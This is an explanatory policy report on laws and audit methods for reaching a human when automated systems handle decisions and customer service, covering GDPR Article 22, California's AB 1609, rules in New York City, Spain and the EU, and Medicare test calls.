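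KFF's figures for 2025 are some of the best recent evidence that outside checks can make review effective. In Medicare Advantage, where a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials. They reversed 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where no automatic outside review follows. The HHS Office of Inspector General has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look more closely at their own denials.

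The comparison is rough because the three programmes cover different people and treatments. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid, without any automatic outside review, so other factors clearly affect reversal rates too. An insurer may also reverse a denial to protect its rating, without rereading the file, though the patient gets the treatment either way.

### When the law counts a review as real

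Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A deployer can escape the restriction by adding a human reviewer, so it has a reason to appoint one who does very little. European data protection authorities try to prevent this in their guidelines. Under these, the oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't cover how much time the reviewer should have or what happens to one who disagrees.

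In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. The ruling is important because the outcome depended on Uber's evidence. Drivers can't know what an employee in another country looked at, but the company can produce its records if the review was real.

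In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. So a case can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a bank employee signs the refusal. A very low override rate could be evidence that the lender draws strongly on the score, because it shows how rarely the lender departs from it, though it doesn't show whether the score was right.

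In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote these rules. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Whether human involvement is meaningful is also the central issue in Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, to build them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

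Article 14 also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the law. Awareness alone may not help much, since briefing people beforehand made no significant difference in a chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues.

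The Digital Services Act requires a platform to decide users' complaints about wrongly removed posts or suspended accounts under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. Small platforms are mostly exempt. The supervision requirement arguably allows an employee to oversee a system that handles thousands of complaints without the employee reading each one. If the complaint form doesn't let users explain themselves or attach evidence, as the Commission alleged about Meta's, the employee also lacks the information to disagree with the system.

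The strictest rules on human oversight are in the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. If the worker asks for a review of the decision, the platform must give a reasoned reply within two weeks. The employees who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so.

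None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. A court following the reasoning in the Uber case would probably consider a 1.2-second review symbolic, but it would need figures on review times like those in Cigna's internal documents, which the company never published.

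## What the law promises and what it leaves open

Rights to human review, such as the one in the GDPR, apply only after a machine has made a decision about someone. A customer with a missing parcel or a confusing bill has no such decision to contest, and needs a law that makes the company put them through to a person. Few places have one. The most detailed is California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

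### What California will require

AB 1609 covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide and protects customers whose account address is in California. Under the signed text on GovBuddy, the business must give customers a simple way to ask for a person, during business hours and on every channel where it offers customer service. It must make a good faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies can instead call back within one business hour.

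Once the customer has reached an agent, the business must also make a good faith effort to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. If it sells online and has a customer service phone line, it must display the number clearly on its website. It may not present a chatbot as a human. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

This is a right to reach a person on request, so customers don't have to wait for the chatbot to fail. The duty also applies to large businesses that have no chatbot.

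### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, got the idea from a call to a pharmacy, according to GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*, which SFGATE first published. After hours on the line trying to get a basic prescription filled, he went there in person. His office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* describes his original proposal, which required a live representative within five minutes. Lobbyists at one point asked for an hour, he told SFGATE, and he settled on 15 minutes.

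The bill lost more than ten minutes along the way:

| Version | Time to reach a person | Total time on hold | Who chooses between a call now and an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | No appointment option reported |
| April 2026 | Good faith effort, 15 minutes | Good faith effort, 1 hour | The customer |
| Signed, September 2026 | Good faith effort, 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day | Good faith effort, 1 hour | The business |

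The April version, summarised in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), would also have required that customers get an estimate of the wait and a choice between text, email and phone, but the later version has neither requirement.

Another change may make the option harder for customers to find. In late June, the bill still required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to ask for a person, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The signed text requires only a simple way, and a business can comply by letting customers use "commonly understood commands". A chat window with no visible button may therefore comply if it responds to the word "agent", but that helps only customers who think to type it.

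Lawmakers also moved the cut-off date for an exemption. The law doesn't require businesses without a customer service phone line to open one, as long as customers can promptly reach an agent some other way. The June text applied this exemption to businesses that had no phone line on 1 January 2026, a date that had already passed. The signed text uses 1 January 2027, so a company that closes its phone line in December 2026 can use the exemption too.

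### Complying while customers go without help

The *good faith* standard leaves the widest gap. A business meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that are designed and intended to achieve compliance, and doesn't have to connect any particular share of callers in time. If 300 of 1,000 customers wait longer than 15 minutes, a prosecutor would have to show that the company's staffing standards were unreasonable or were never meant to achieve compliance. Internal forecasts could be the best evidence. If a company forecast that it needed nine people and scheduled only eight, it would find it hard to argue that it intended to comply.

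The time limit also doesn't cover people who hang up. In the earlier example of such a team, the average time in the queue was just under 2 minutes, and almost nobody who stayed on the line would have waited 15 minutes. That company could meet the time limit for nearly every caller it answered, even though about 19% of all callers gave up.

The appointment alternative allows a much longer wait. A customer who asks for a person at 4 p.m. on Friday could get an appointment for Monday afternoon. An appointment that late is fine for a billing question but no help in stopping a fraudulent transfer. The law has no rule for customers who miss the call because they are at work.

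Business hours can be ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. That is 50 or 56 of the 168 hours in a week, so a business can leave customers with only a chatbot at least two thirds of the time.

The duty to connect or respond within 15 minutes also doesn't apply to requests that arrive by email, web form or voicemail. A company that steered people from its chat window to a form might argue that the 15-minute limit didn't apply. The counter-argument is that the chat window itself must let customers ask for an agent.

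A customer who reaches an agent may still get nowhere, because the law's definition of an agent doesn't mention authority to resolve the problem. In June a coalition of 19 organisations asked lawmakers, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute requirement or only one able to resolve the issue. The signed text doesn't expressly settle the point, but its definition favours the weaker reading, that any representative is enough. A company could stay within every limit while a customer waits 14 minutes for an employee who can't issue refunds, then sits through three 15-minute holds between other employees who can't either, a total of 59 minutes.

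### Who is left out

The law excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" with a chance to pay later, but it still covers sales of goods. The exclusion leaves out most users of free social networks and apps, including people whose accounts an automated filter has closed. It may also leave out some paying customers. Suppose a music service has a free version with advertisements and a subscription for $12 a month. The words "parts of services" suggest that only the free version is excluded, but the company could argue that the whole service offers a free option. If that argument succeeded, a service could easily avoid the law by adding a basic free tier.

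People without an account may have no claim under AB 1609, because the law determines a customer's residence from the account address. The text is unclear, though, since it also refers to prospective customers. It isn't obvious that the law would help someone without an account, such as the person who complained to the CFPB about a debt collector's login page.

The new law exempts credit bureaus, so it doesn't help a Californian in the position of the mortgage applicant whose credit report appeared frozen. Hospitals are exempt for communications about care, billing, insurance and prior authorisation. Telecoms and water companies are exempt for services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. The law covers only private businesses, not public agencies, so it doesn't help someone whose benefits have stopped either.

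A business is also not liable if it fails to comply because of unforeseen circumstances or an emergency, and the law counts information technology outages as emergencies. This exemption is reasonable for a regional power cut, but it is less clear whether it would protect a company that broke its own chat button and didn't check it for a week.

### Who can enforce it

Only public prosecutors can bring a case under AB 1609. Customers may still try to sue under California's general unfair competition law, which covers breaches of other statutes, but only if they have lost money and not just time.

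Prosecutors will often lack data. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a submission from a free-market think tank, noted in March that businesses would not have to log or report response times. The attorney general would then have to prove repeated failures from consumer complaints alone. The signed text still does not require logging, and it drops the March version's requirement that businesses maintain a complaint process.

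The penalties are small for a large company unless they add up: one with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The Chamber asked that violations not be counted per customer or per call, and that businesses get a chance to fix a first violation before paying. The signed text includes neither request, but it does not specify how to count violations. A court may have to decide whether 300 late connections are 300 violations or one.

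### The business case against the clock

The Chamber's main objections were cost and peaks in demand. It argued that, without callbacks and appointments, companies would have to staff the whole day for their busiest hour. The Reason Foundation made a similar point about the five-minute version, noting that companies use chatbots partly to handle those peaks.

Erlang's formula gives a rough idea of the cost. The chance of waiting longer than a time t is:

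P × e^(−(N − A) × t / T)

P is the chance of having to wait at all, N the number of employees, A the load and T the average handling time. For the phone line in the section on understaffing, with a load of 9 and calls averaging 9 minutes, 13 employees would keep about 98% of waits under five minutes, and 11 would keep about the same share under 15 minutes. The compromise on timing therefore lets this company employ about two fewer people, and the appointment option could reduce the number further. The Chamber predicts higher prices for consumers in its letter but gives no figure.

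The coalition also warned that a uniform limit on waiting times would stop companies from answering urgent calls first. Under the signed law, companies can still connect a customer with a stolen card at once and give one with a routine question an appointment. Third, the coalition warned that hurried agents would make mistakes and skip security checks. The law limits waiting time and not the length of a conversation, though a manager with a long queue may still press staff to finish quickly.

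Internet.Works, a group of midsize technology companies, argued that the bill would discourage helpful AI tools, because offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger duties towards all users. This argument is weak against the signed law, because dropping the chatbot wouldn't remove the duties. The group's complaint about free services doesn't apply either, since the law excludes them. Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) objected in August to covering services that businesses sell to each other. The signed law protects only natural persons and exempts lines reserved for business customers.

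The Reason Foundation proposed instead judging companies by whether customers get their problems resolved, by a human or a machine. Unlike a time limit, this standard would address the gap over authority, but compliance would be much harder to measure. A company could score well by counting every closed chat as resolved, so somebody would have to ask customers or check their accounts afterwards.

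### The case for a right to a person

Zbur told SFGATE that he wanted people who call during their lunch hour to finish before it ends, but the bill's appointment option undercuts that aim. He also said the bill makes allowance for disasters when everyone calls at once. He argues more broadly that chatbots do well with simple questions such as opening hours but can't handle many complicated ones, and that people who can't get a prescription or medical help may come to harm.

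The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, represents many customer service workers. It argued that human help is more effective and better for privacy. Like the companies, the union has an interest in the outcome. In *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California*, it presented the state's new laws as protecting workers from surveillance and replacement by AI.

Supporters could also point to an Ipsos survey, cited by the Assembly committee, in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem. Stated preferences may exaggerate the need, however, because much of the reluctance to use bots that Kagan and colleagues measured came from the risk of being passed on afterward.

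A right to reach a person on request could also make other customers wait longer if people with forgotten passwords skip the bot and fill the queue. The added wait depends on how much spare capacity the company has. Suppose the bot on the same phone line handles 40 easy requests an hour, and half of those customers now insist on a person. With 12 employees, the average wait rises from 48 seconds to about a minute. With 10, it rises from 6 minutes to nearly 12. The right therefore adds very little to other customers' waits if the company has adequate staff. The objection is strongest for companies that were already short of staff, but their customers also need the right most.

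### New York City's proposal

New York City's proposed rule would require companies to disclose automated systems. According to Brinsa, it would also be a deceptive and unconscionable practice under the rule for a company to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give people irrelevant or wrong answers. This standard is closer to the Reason Foundation's idea than California's time limit is, because it depends on whether the answers address the problem.

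A business that gives people no way to reach a person would be presumed to be breaking the rule unless it could show otherwise, whereas in California the prosecutor has to prove the violation. People would also be able to ask for a person in one step and be told the estimated wait. California dropped the wait estimate.

The alternatives weaken this requirement considerably. If nobody is available or the line is unreasonably long, Brinsa reports, the business can instead post its staffed hours, give a phone number or email address, offer texting, live chat or a contact form, or let the customer request a callback within a stated time. Posted hours help a customer plan the next attempt but don't connect them to anyone. The proposal sets no figure comparable to California's 15 minutes, so a company and the city could disagree about when a line becomes unreasonably long.

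The rule would reach many more companies. Sundaram reported that it would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever its headquarters, and to any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the agency behind the rule. The agency has gained funding and staff under Samuel Levine.

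Before the public hearing scheduled for 19 November, Levine said the start date would depend on how many comments arrived, and that companies would then get a transition period. City rules normally take effect at least 30 days after the final version is published, so even a rule adopted immediately after the hearing would not have bound anyone by early December.

### Rules with a number in them

Washington State has long had a more measurable rule for telephone companies. If a company answers calls to its business office or repair centre with an automated system, the recording must offer a live representative, or transfer the caller to one, within the first 60 seconds. The average monthly wait for callers who choose to speak to a representative may not exceed 60 seconds from the time they select that option.

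Anyone can test the first part of the rule by timing a single call, and a company can't defend a three-minute recording by pointing to good faith. The second part uses an average, so many short waits can hide a few very long ones. The rule covers only one industry, and as in California, it doesn't require the representative to be able to fix anything.

Spain went further in December 2025 with Law 10/2025 on customer service, which gave companies a year to adapt. It covers large companies (broadly, those with at least 250 employees or more than €50 million in turnover) and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. Customers can ask for a person. Companies may not rely on automated systems alone and must answer 95% of calls in under three minutes on average.

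Because the rule combines a percentage with an average, a company can comply while some callers wait a long time. Suppose a company gets 100 calls and the five slowest are excluded. If 85 of the remaining callers wait one minute and ten wait 15 minutes, the average is about two and a half minutes. The company passes, although at least one caller in ten waited 15 minutes. Spain also generally requires companies to resolve complaints within 15 working days. A company can still refuse a valid complaint within that time, but it can't keep transferring the customer indefinitely.

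### The European Union

EU law gives consumers a right to deal with a person when they buy financial services at a distance, such as a loan or an insurance policy taken out online. Directive 2023/2673 required member states to apply this right from 19 June 2026. If a company uses online tools such as a chatbot or robo-adviser to explain a product, the customer can ask for and obtain human intervention before signing, in the same language as the information about the contract.

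After the customer signs, the right applies only "in justified cases", which the directive doesn't define. A dispute over a charge two years later may or may not qualify. The customer is best protected before signing, when the company is still trying to make a sale and has good reason to answer anyway. The directive also sets no time limit, so how quickly the customer gets an answer depends on national rules and on the company.

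A wider EU right may follow. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law, and its 2025 consultation covered the difficulty of reaching a human when a company uses a chatbot. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the end of 2026. A proposal creates no duties for companies until the European Parliament and national governments agree on a text.

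### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who is covered | What counts as access | Time limit | Main exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 (from 1 January 2027) | Private businesses above $500 million in revenue | Any human agent, or an appointment with one | Good faith effort: 15 minutes, or one business day for an appointment | Services with a free option, hospitals, credit bureaus, some utilities | Public prosecutors; up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 |
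| New York City (proposed) | Companies doing business in the city that use automated customer service | A one-step request for a person, or one of seven alternatives | None fixed; estimated wait | Alternatives allowed when staff are unavailable or the line is unreasonably long | City agency; $525, $1,050, then $3,500 |
| Washington State | Telephone companies | Option to speak to a live representative | Option within 60 seconds; average answer within another 60 | Calls outside business hours | State utility regulator |
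| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Large companies and providers of basic services | A person on request | 95% of calls in under 3 minutes on average | Most smaller companies | Consumer authorities |
| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | Sellers of financial services at a distance | Human intervention on request | None | After signing, only "justified cases" | National authorities |

None of the rules in the access column requires the person a caller reaches to have the authority to act. Spain's deadline for complaints comes closest, because it requires the company to produce a result, whoever answers the phone.

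### Federal proposals in the United States

US federal law gives people no general right to reach a person. President Biden took up complaints about doom loops in 2024, and the CFPB planned a rule for financial companies, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2026 analysis described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. In August, the column *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* contrasted the states' new laws with the lack of federal action.

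In the summer of 2025, two US senators introduced a bill that would require call centre agents to disclose at once where they are and whether they are AI. Customers could then ask for a transfer to a US call centre. The bill is partly meant to keep jobs in the country, and a customer who already has a helpful agent abroad would gain little from being moved to a US queue.

Sundaram cites a count by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, of more than 120 chatbot bills in 37 states. Most of the laws that have passed address safety, especially for children, or require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Few if any focus on customer service.

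## How to audit whether a human is available

The phone figures that US and British agencies publish look better than callers' experience mainly because they exclude some callers. An audit should start with everyone who asked for a person, including those who gave up, and follow them until they got help or stopped trying. The audit needs more than one source of data, because a deployer's records miss some of the people it failed to help.

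### What to count

Suppose 1,000 people ask a deployer for a human in one week, with these invented results:

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| An employee answered within 15 minutes | 520 |
| An employee answered later than that | 130 |
| An employee called back and reached them | 100 |
| They hung up or closed the chat | 180 |
| The deployer cut them off or never called back | 70 |

The deployer could truthfully say it answers 80% of calls within 15 minutes, because 520 is 80% of the 650 calls its staff picked up, but the reach rate at 15 minutes is 52%.

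An auditor would want at least five measures:

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Reach rate | People connected to a human within a stated time | Everyone who asked for one |
| Time to a person | Minutes from the request to the conversation, including the wait for a callback | Everyone who asked for one |
| Abandonment after asking | People who left before a human answered | Everyone who asked for one |
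| Repeat contact | People who came back about the same matter within a set period, on any channel | Everyone whose first contact ended, with or without a human |
| Cases changed | Cases that someone with authority changed | Everyone who asked for a person to correct something |

Abandonment after asking is 18% in this example. The 7% whom the deployer cut off or forgot belong in a separate count, because they didn't choose to leave.

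It is better to report how long it took for half of everyone who asked to reach a person, and how long it took for nine in ten, than to report an average wait. An average leaves out the 250 people who never reached anyone, because they have no waiting time. Here half got through within 15 minutes, but the share who got through never reached nine in ten.

The share of cases that staff changed means little without an estimate of how many needed changing. Suppose staff reversed 90 of 600 disputed charges, and an independent check of a random sample suggests that about 200 of the 600 were wrong. In that case, staff corrected at most about 45% of the errors.

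Official definitions often capture only part of whether callers can reach a person. AHCCCS, Arizona's Medicaid agency, defines the service level of its health plans' phone lines as calls answered within 45 seconds, divided by all calls that were answered, abandoned or met with a busy signal, so people who gave up are counted. But AHCCCS measures speed of answer only until an employee or the automated system picks up, so a plan whose phone menu answers on the first ring will score well however long callers wait for an employee.

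The agency's monthly abandonment rate is an average of the daily rates, which gives a quiet day the same weight as a busy one. If 300 of 1,000 callers give up on Monday and 2 of 100 on Sunday, the average of the two daily rates is 16%, although 27% of all callers gave up.

The New Mexico Human Services Department's *Centennial Care Reporting Instructions* (2019) distinguish two averages that are easy to confuse. The average speed of answer includes callers who got through at once, while the average wait time covers only those who had to queue. In the earlier example of a line with 14 employees, the average speed of answer would be 16 seconds and the average wait time would be 90 seconds.

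New Mexico also counts only calls that a "live voice" answers, which excludes bots. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *DY12 Q2 Attachment D* reports that one group of lines received 20,125 calls in July 2024. Callers abandoned 1.1% of them, and a live voice answered 92.7% within 30 seconds, against a standard of 90%. These figures come from call centre logs rather than outside tests, but they suggest that fast human service is possible on a fairly large scale.

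### Test contacts, logs and sludge audits

Anyone can make test contacts without the deployer's permission, but the results are a poor guide to how many customers give up, because testers keep going for as long as their instructions require. Testers also tend to ask clearly for a human, and they rarely have a real problem for an employee to solve.

A deployer's logs cover thousands of real customers, but an outsider usually needs a regulator's order to see them. The logs also flag a request for a human only if the software recognised it. To find the requests it missed, an auditor can read a random sample of the conversations that the bot recorded as finished.

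For example, suppose a log records 4,000 requests for a person, of which 3,200 succeeded, so the reach rate is 80%. The auditor reads 400 of the 10,000 chats in which the software registered no request and finds that the customer asked for a person in 32 of them, or 8%. At that rate, the software missed about 800 requests across all 10,000 chats. If none of those customers reached anyone, the reach rate falls to 3,200 out of 4,800, or 67%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between 63% and 71%.

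Test contacts can also reveal gaps in the log. If testers made 300 requests and only 255 appear, the log is missing 15% of them. It probably misses at least that share of real customers' requests, which are often worded less clearly. Neither check counts people who gave up on the help page and never opened a chat.

A *sludge audit* looks at that earlier stage by listing every step a customer must take and how long each one lasts. The government of New South Wales, Australia, has published a method for public services, in which officials map the process from the customer's side, estimate how long it takes and assess how hard it is to get through. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, worked with New South Wales to bring the approach to other governments. *Fixing Frictions* (2024) describes the results, with particular attention to stress, confusion and other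 psychological burdens.

An auditor could compare two tasks at the same company. Suppose paying a bill takes 3 steps and 2 minutes, while disputing a charge takes 11 steps and 64 minutes, most of it waiting. If 30,000 customers a year dispute a charge, they spend 32,000 hours on it, worth $640,000 at $20 an hour. Some of the difference is justified, because only the dispute requires evidence. With the steps listed, the auditor can question each one, for example by asking why the customer has to enter the account number three times.

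A sludge audit describes what a patient person could do. It can't show how many customers drop out at each step, and the auditor, who has studied the process, may find it easier than customers do.

### Medicare's test calls

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare in the United States, has made test calls to private health plans for years. *2022 Part C and Part D Call Center Monitoring* (Chavez-Valdez, 2021), a memo to the plans, describes two studies.

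One study timed the phone lines for existing members and for pharmacies over four consecutive weeks in each quarter. Plans had to keep the average hold time to 2 minutes and unexpectedly drop no more than 5% of calls, with some allowance for the margin of error. Hold time began after the phone menu or recorded greeting ended, so a long menu did not add to it.

The other study ran from about February to June and tested the lines for people considering a plan. Callers checked whether they could get help in Spanish, Cantonese, Mandarin, Vietnamese, French or Tagalog, and through a *TTY*, a text telephone for people with hearing or speech disabilities. They also checked whether the answers were accurate.

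Several of the rules would suit an audit of chatbots:

- A message asking callers to leave their number doesn't count as success.
- Someone testing in Vietnamese doesn't choose a menu option that is offered only in English, because a caller who speaks no English couldn't do so either.
- The caller asks, "Are you the right person to answer questions about" the plan? If the employee says no and doesn't transfer the call to someone who can say yes, the call fails.
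- An employee who insists on a name or membership number before answering that question also fails.

According to the memo, every year CMS encountered menus that kept repeating without a live representative ever answering. A plan could comply by connecting callers to a human if they pressed nothing.

Asking whether the employee is the right person is an easy way to check that they can help, but it only checks whether they can provide information. On the lines for existing members, the callers asked nothing further, so an employee who could explain a denied claim but couldn't reopen it would have passed.

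Language and TTY calls also affected a plan's *star rating*, a public score from one to five that people use to compare plans. According to CMS's *Defendants’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), each call centre gets about 60 anonymous test calls a year for this measure, which is the number of completed contacts divided by the number attempted. A call fails if the caller spends more than 10 minutes in the menu or on hold. After an employee answers, the plan has another 8 minutes to bring in an interpreter and answer the opening question.

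The ratings are worth a lot of money to plans. Plans with at least four stars qualify for bonus payments. A plan that offers to cover people for less than the government's benchmark also gets back a share of the difference based on its rating, to spend on extra benefits or lower premiums. If its offer is $1,000 below the benchmark, it gets $700 with 4.5 stars or more, $650 with 3.5 or 4, and $500 with fewer than 3.5.

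### A silent call in French

In 2024 a single test call led to a lawsuit. The caller rang a call centre shared by several UnitedHealthcare plans and pressed 6 for French. He heard a fragment of a voice, said "hello" or "allô", and then heard nothing for about eight minutes, until the call centre hung up. CMS scored the call as a failure. It was the only failed language call that counted against the centre, but one failure was enough to rule out five stars on that measure, and several plans lost half a star from their overall rating.

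UnitedHealthcare sued, and the judge sided with it on the main point (Kernodle, 2024, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*). CMS's guidelines treat a call as connected once the caller reaches an employee, and CMS conceded that this had happened. The caller was then supposed to ask the opening question. He never did, so under the guidelines the employee could not have failed to answer it. CMS objected that nobody would question a silent line, but the judge replied that CMS had written the rules and was responsible for any absurd results. The judge ordered CMS to recalculate the ratings without the call. CMS appealed but later dropped the case, according to HealthExec's *CMS drops lawsuit against UnitedHealth over Medicare Advantage star rating*.

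A French-speaking pensioner on that call would have got no help, whatever the guidelines said. One more rule would have prevented the dispute: if the line is silent after the greeting, the tester asks the question anyway, waits a fixed time, then hangs up and records a failure. Recording the call at both ends would also help show whose equipment was at fault. CMS had earlier thrown out a failed call to another insurer, Elevance, because that was unclear.

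The rule that a centre could not get five stars if it failed a single call was also harsh. The centre received 64 test calls, 48 in foreign languages and 16 by TTY. A centre that handles 99% of such calls properly would still have a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of failing at least one and missing the top score. A centre that fails one call in 20 would have a 4% chance of a perfect result.

CMS has since decided to remove the measure from the star ratings, starting with those for 2028. PQA, which develops measures of medication quality, reports in *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026) that CMS made the decision because plans consistently scored high on measures of this kind and because, with so few observations, a small change could move a rating. CMS will still publish the results and monitor the plans. Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to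 Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage* notes that insurers had challenged the call centre and appeals measures as unfair.

CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) removes 11 measures, including the call tests. Others, covering complaints, customer service and how plans handle appeals, will be removed a year later. Some commenters on the proposal suggested raising the thresholds instead, or penalising plans whose performance slipped.

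High scores could mean that the tests had become unnecessary, or that plans answered the phone because money depended on it. If the published scores fall once they no longer affect payments, the money was probably part of the reason plans answered.

A regulator also needs clear legal authority to tie payments to such tests. Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars A Federal Court Again Upends CMS’s Medicare Advantage Ratings* describes how the insurer Clover later got a court to set aside its 2026 rating by arguing that CMS could not use certain measures at all.

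### Ghost directories

Test calls to doctors and therapists have had much worse results. US health insurers publish directories of providers their members can see. A *ghost* is a listed provider whom patients can't reach or can't get an appointment with.

In a 2015 study, Monica Malowney and colleagues posed as patients and called 360 psychiatrists listed by one large insurer in Boston, Chicago and Houston. They got appointments with 26% of them. In 2023, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee tried 120 mental health listings from 12 Medicare Advantage plans in six states and could make an appointment 18% of the time. Later that year, the New York attorney general's office reported on calls to nearly 400 listings from 13 health plans and classified 86% as ghost listings.

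These studies counted an appointment as success. If they had counted any answered call, many practices that took no new patients would have passed. An audit of an escalation path needs an equally concrete outcome, such as a refund or a reopened account.

The Senate study also shows how little auditors can learn about one company from a small sample. Senate staff called ten listings per plan, and if two of the ten led to an appointment, the plan's true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The calls were enough to show that the directories were poor as a group, but not to rank the plans.

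### What New York City would make businesses record

New York City's proposed rule would give a regulator business records to check in addition to test contacts. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, businesses would have to keep logs of automated interactions that distinguish reaching a person from joining a queue or receiving an alternative such as a contact form. At least once a year, they would also have to count the contacts resolved without a transfer and the contacts from people who had already used the system within the past 72 hours.

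The logs could show if a company advertises access to a person but mostly gives people a form. The yearly counts would help show whether its bot solves problems. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 automated interactions and say they resolved 7,000 without a transfer. At the first, 500 interactions involved someone who had recently used the bot, compared with 3,000 at the second. The city would have good reason to look at the second company first, especially as the rule, as quoted by Sundaram, would require help in a "reasonable and timely manner".

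The second company's repeat contacts could still have an innocent explanation, such as customers checking every day on their parcels. Unless the company also reports how many "resolved" interactions led to another contact, the city can't tell whether the people who returned were the ones the bot had supposedly helped.

A 72-hour limit also misses slow failures. Someone told to allow five working days for a refund will come back on day six or later. A customer who gives up on the chat and phones instead may also be missed if the two systems don't share customer records. The result also depends heavily on whether a company is allowed to count every chat the customer closed as resolved.

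The logs don't record whether the person who answered corrected the charge, or whether anyone made the promised callback. The city could find out by choosing 200 logged transfers at random and asking those customers a month later whether they got what they needed. A better yearly figure would be the share of supposedly resolved interactions followed within 30 days by another contact, on any channel, about the same matter.

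### A protocol for test contacts

An audit could start with 300 test contacts to one deployer. The auditor writes a script for each common issue, such as a double charge, a locked account or a missing delivery, and each script includes a plain request for a person. A computer assigns each contact to a random day and time within opening hours, so that testers can't avoid Monday mornings. Chavez-Valdez's memo reported longer holds early in the week and at the start of the year.

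Fluent speakers should make some of the test contacts in the other languages that the deployer's customers speak, and regular users of screen readers, TTYs and relay services should make others. A sighted tester trying a screen reader will have trouble with things that a practised user handles easily, and may miss the problems that practised users do have.

The wait runs from the tester's first request for a person until a person responds. A tester might spend 4 minutes in a menu before being able to ask, then 3 minutes answering the bot's questions, then 9 minutes in a queue. The wait is 12 minutes from the request, but it would be 9 if measured from the start of the queue and 16 from the start of the call. The starting point could determine whether the contact meets a limit like California's 15 minutes. Recording all three times is useful because they can help identify different faults.

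Testers should wait up to an hour. CMS's callers give up after 10 minutes, which is long enough to check a short wait-time standard but too short to distinguish a 12-minute wait from a 50-minute one. If the deployer offers a callback, the tester accepts it on half the contacts and stays on hold for the rest, and continues timing the wait in both cases.

Software can now hold a convincing phone conversation, so the tester also has to check that the employee is human. The tester can start by asking directly. A regulator running the audit can also match the time of the contact to the deployer's staff records.

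To find out whether the person can act, the tester needs an error for them to correct. With the deployer's cooperation, a senior manager outside customer service can place a wrong $10 charge on a set of test accounts and tell nobody else. The contact succeeds if the deployer refunds the $10 within, say, two weeks without another request. Without that cooperation, the tester can recruit customers who have a real dispute and ask them to keep a diary of every contact. If neither is possible, the tester can ask the person, "If you find that this charge is wrong, can you reverse it yourself?" The answer is weaker evidence, because employees may overstate what they can do.

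The auditor should publish the scoring rules before the first contact, including how to score silence, dropped lines and wrong numbers. Two people should score each recording separately. The deployer should then be able to see the results and dispute individual contacts before publication, as Medicare plans can.

### How certain the result is

If 240 of 300 test contacts succeed, the rate is 80%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is:

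1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of contacts. If p is 0.8 and n is 300, the margin is about 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 75.5% and 84.5%.

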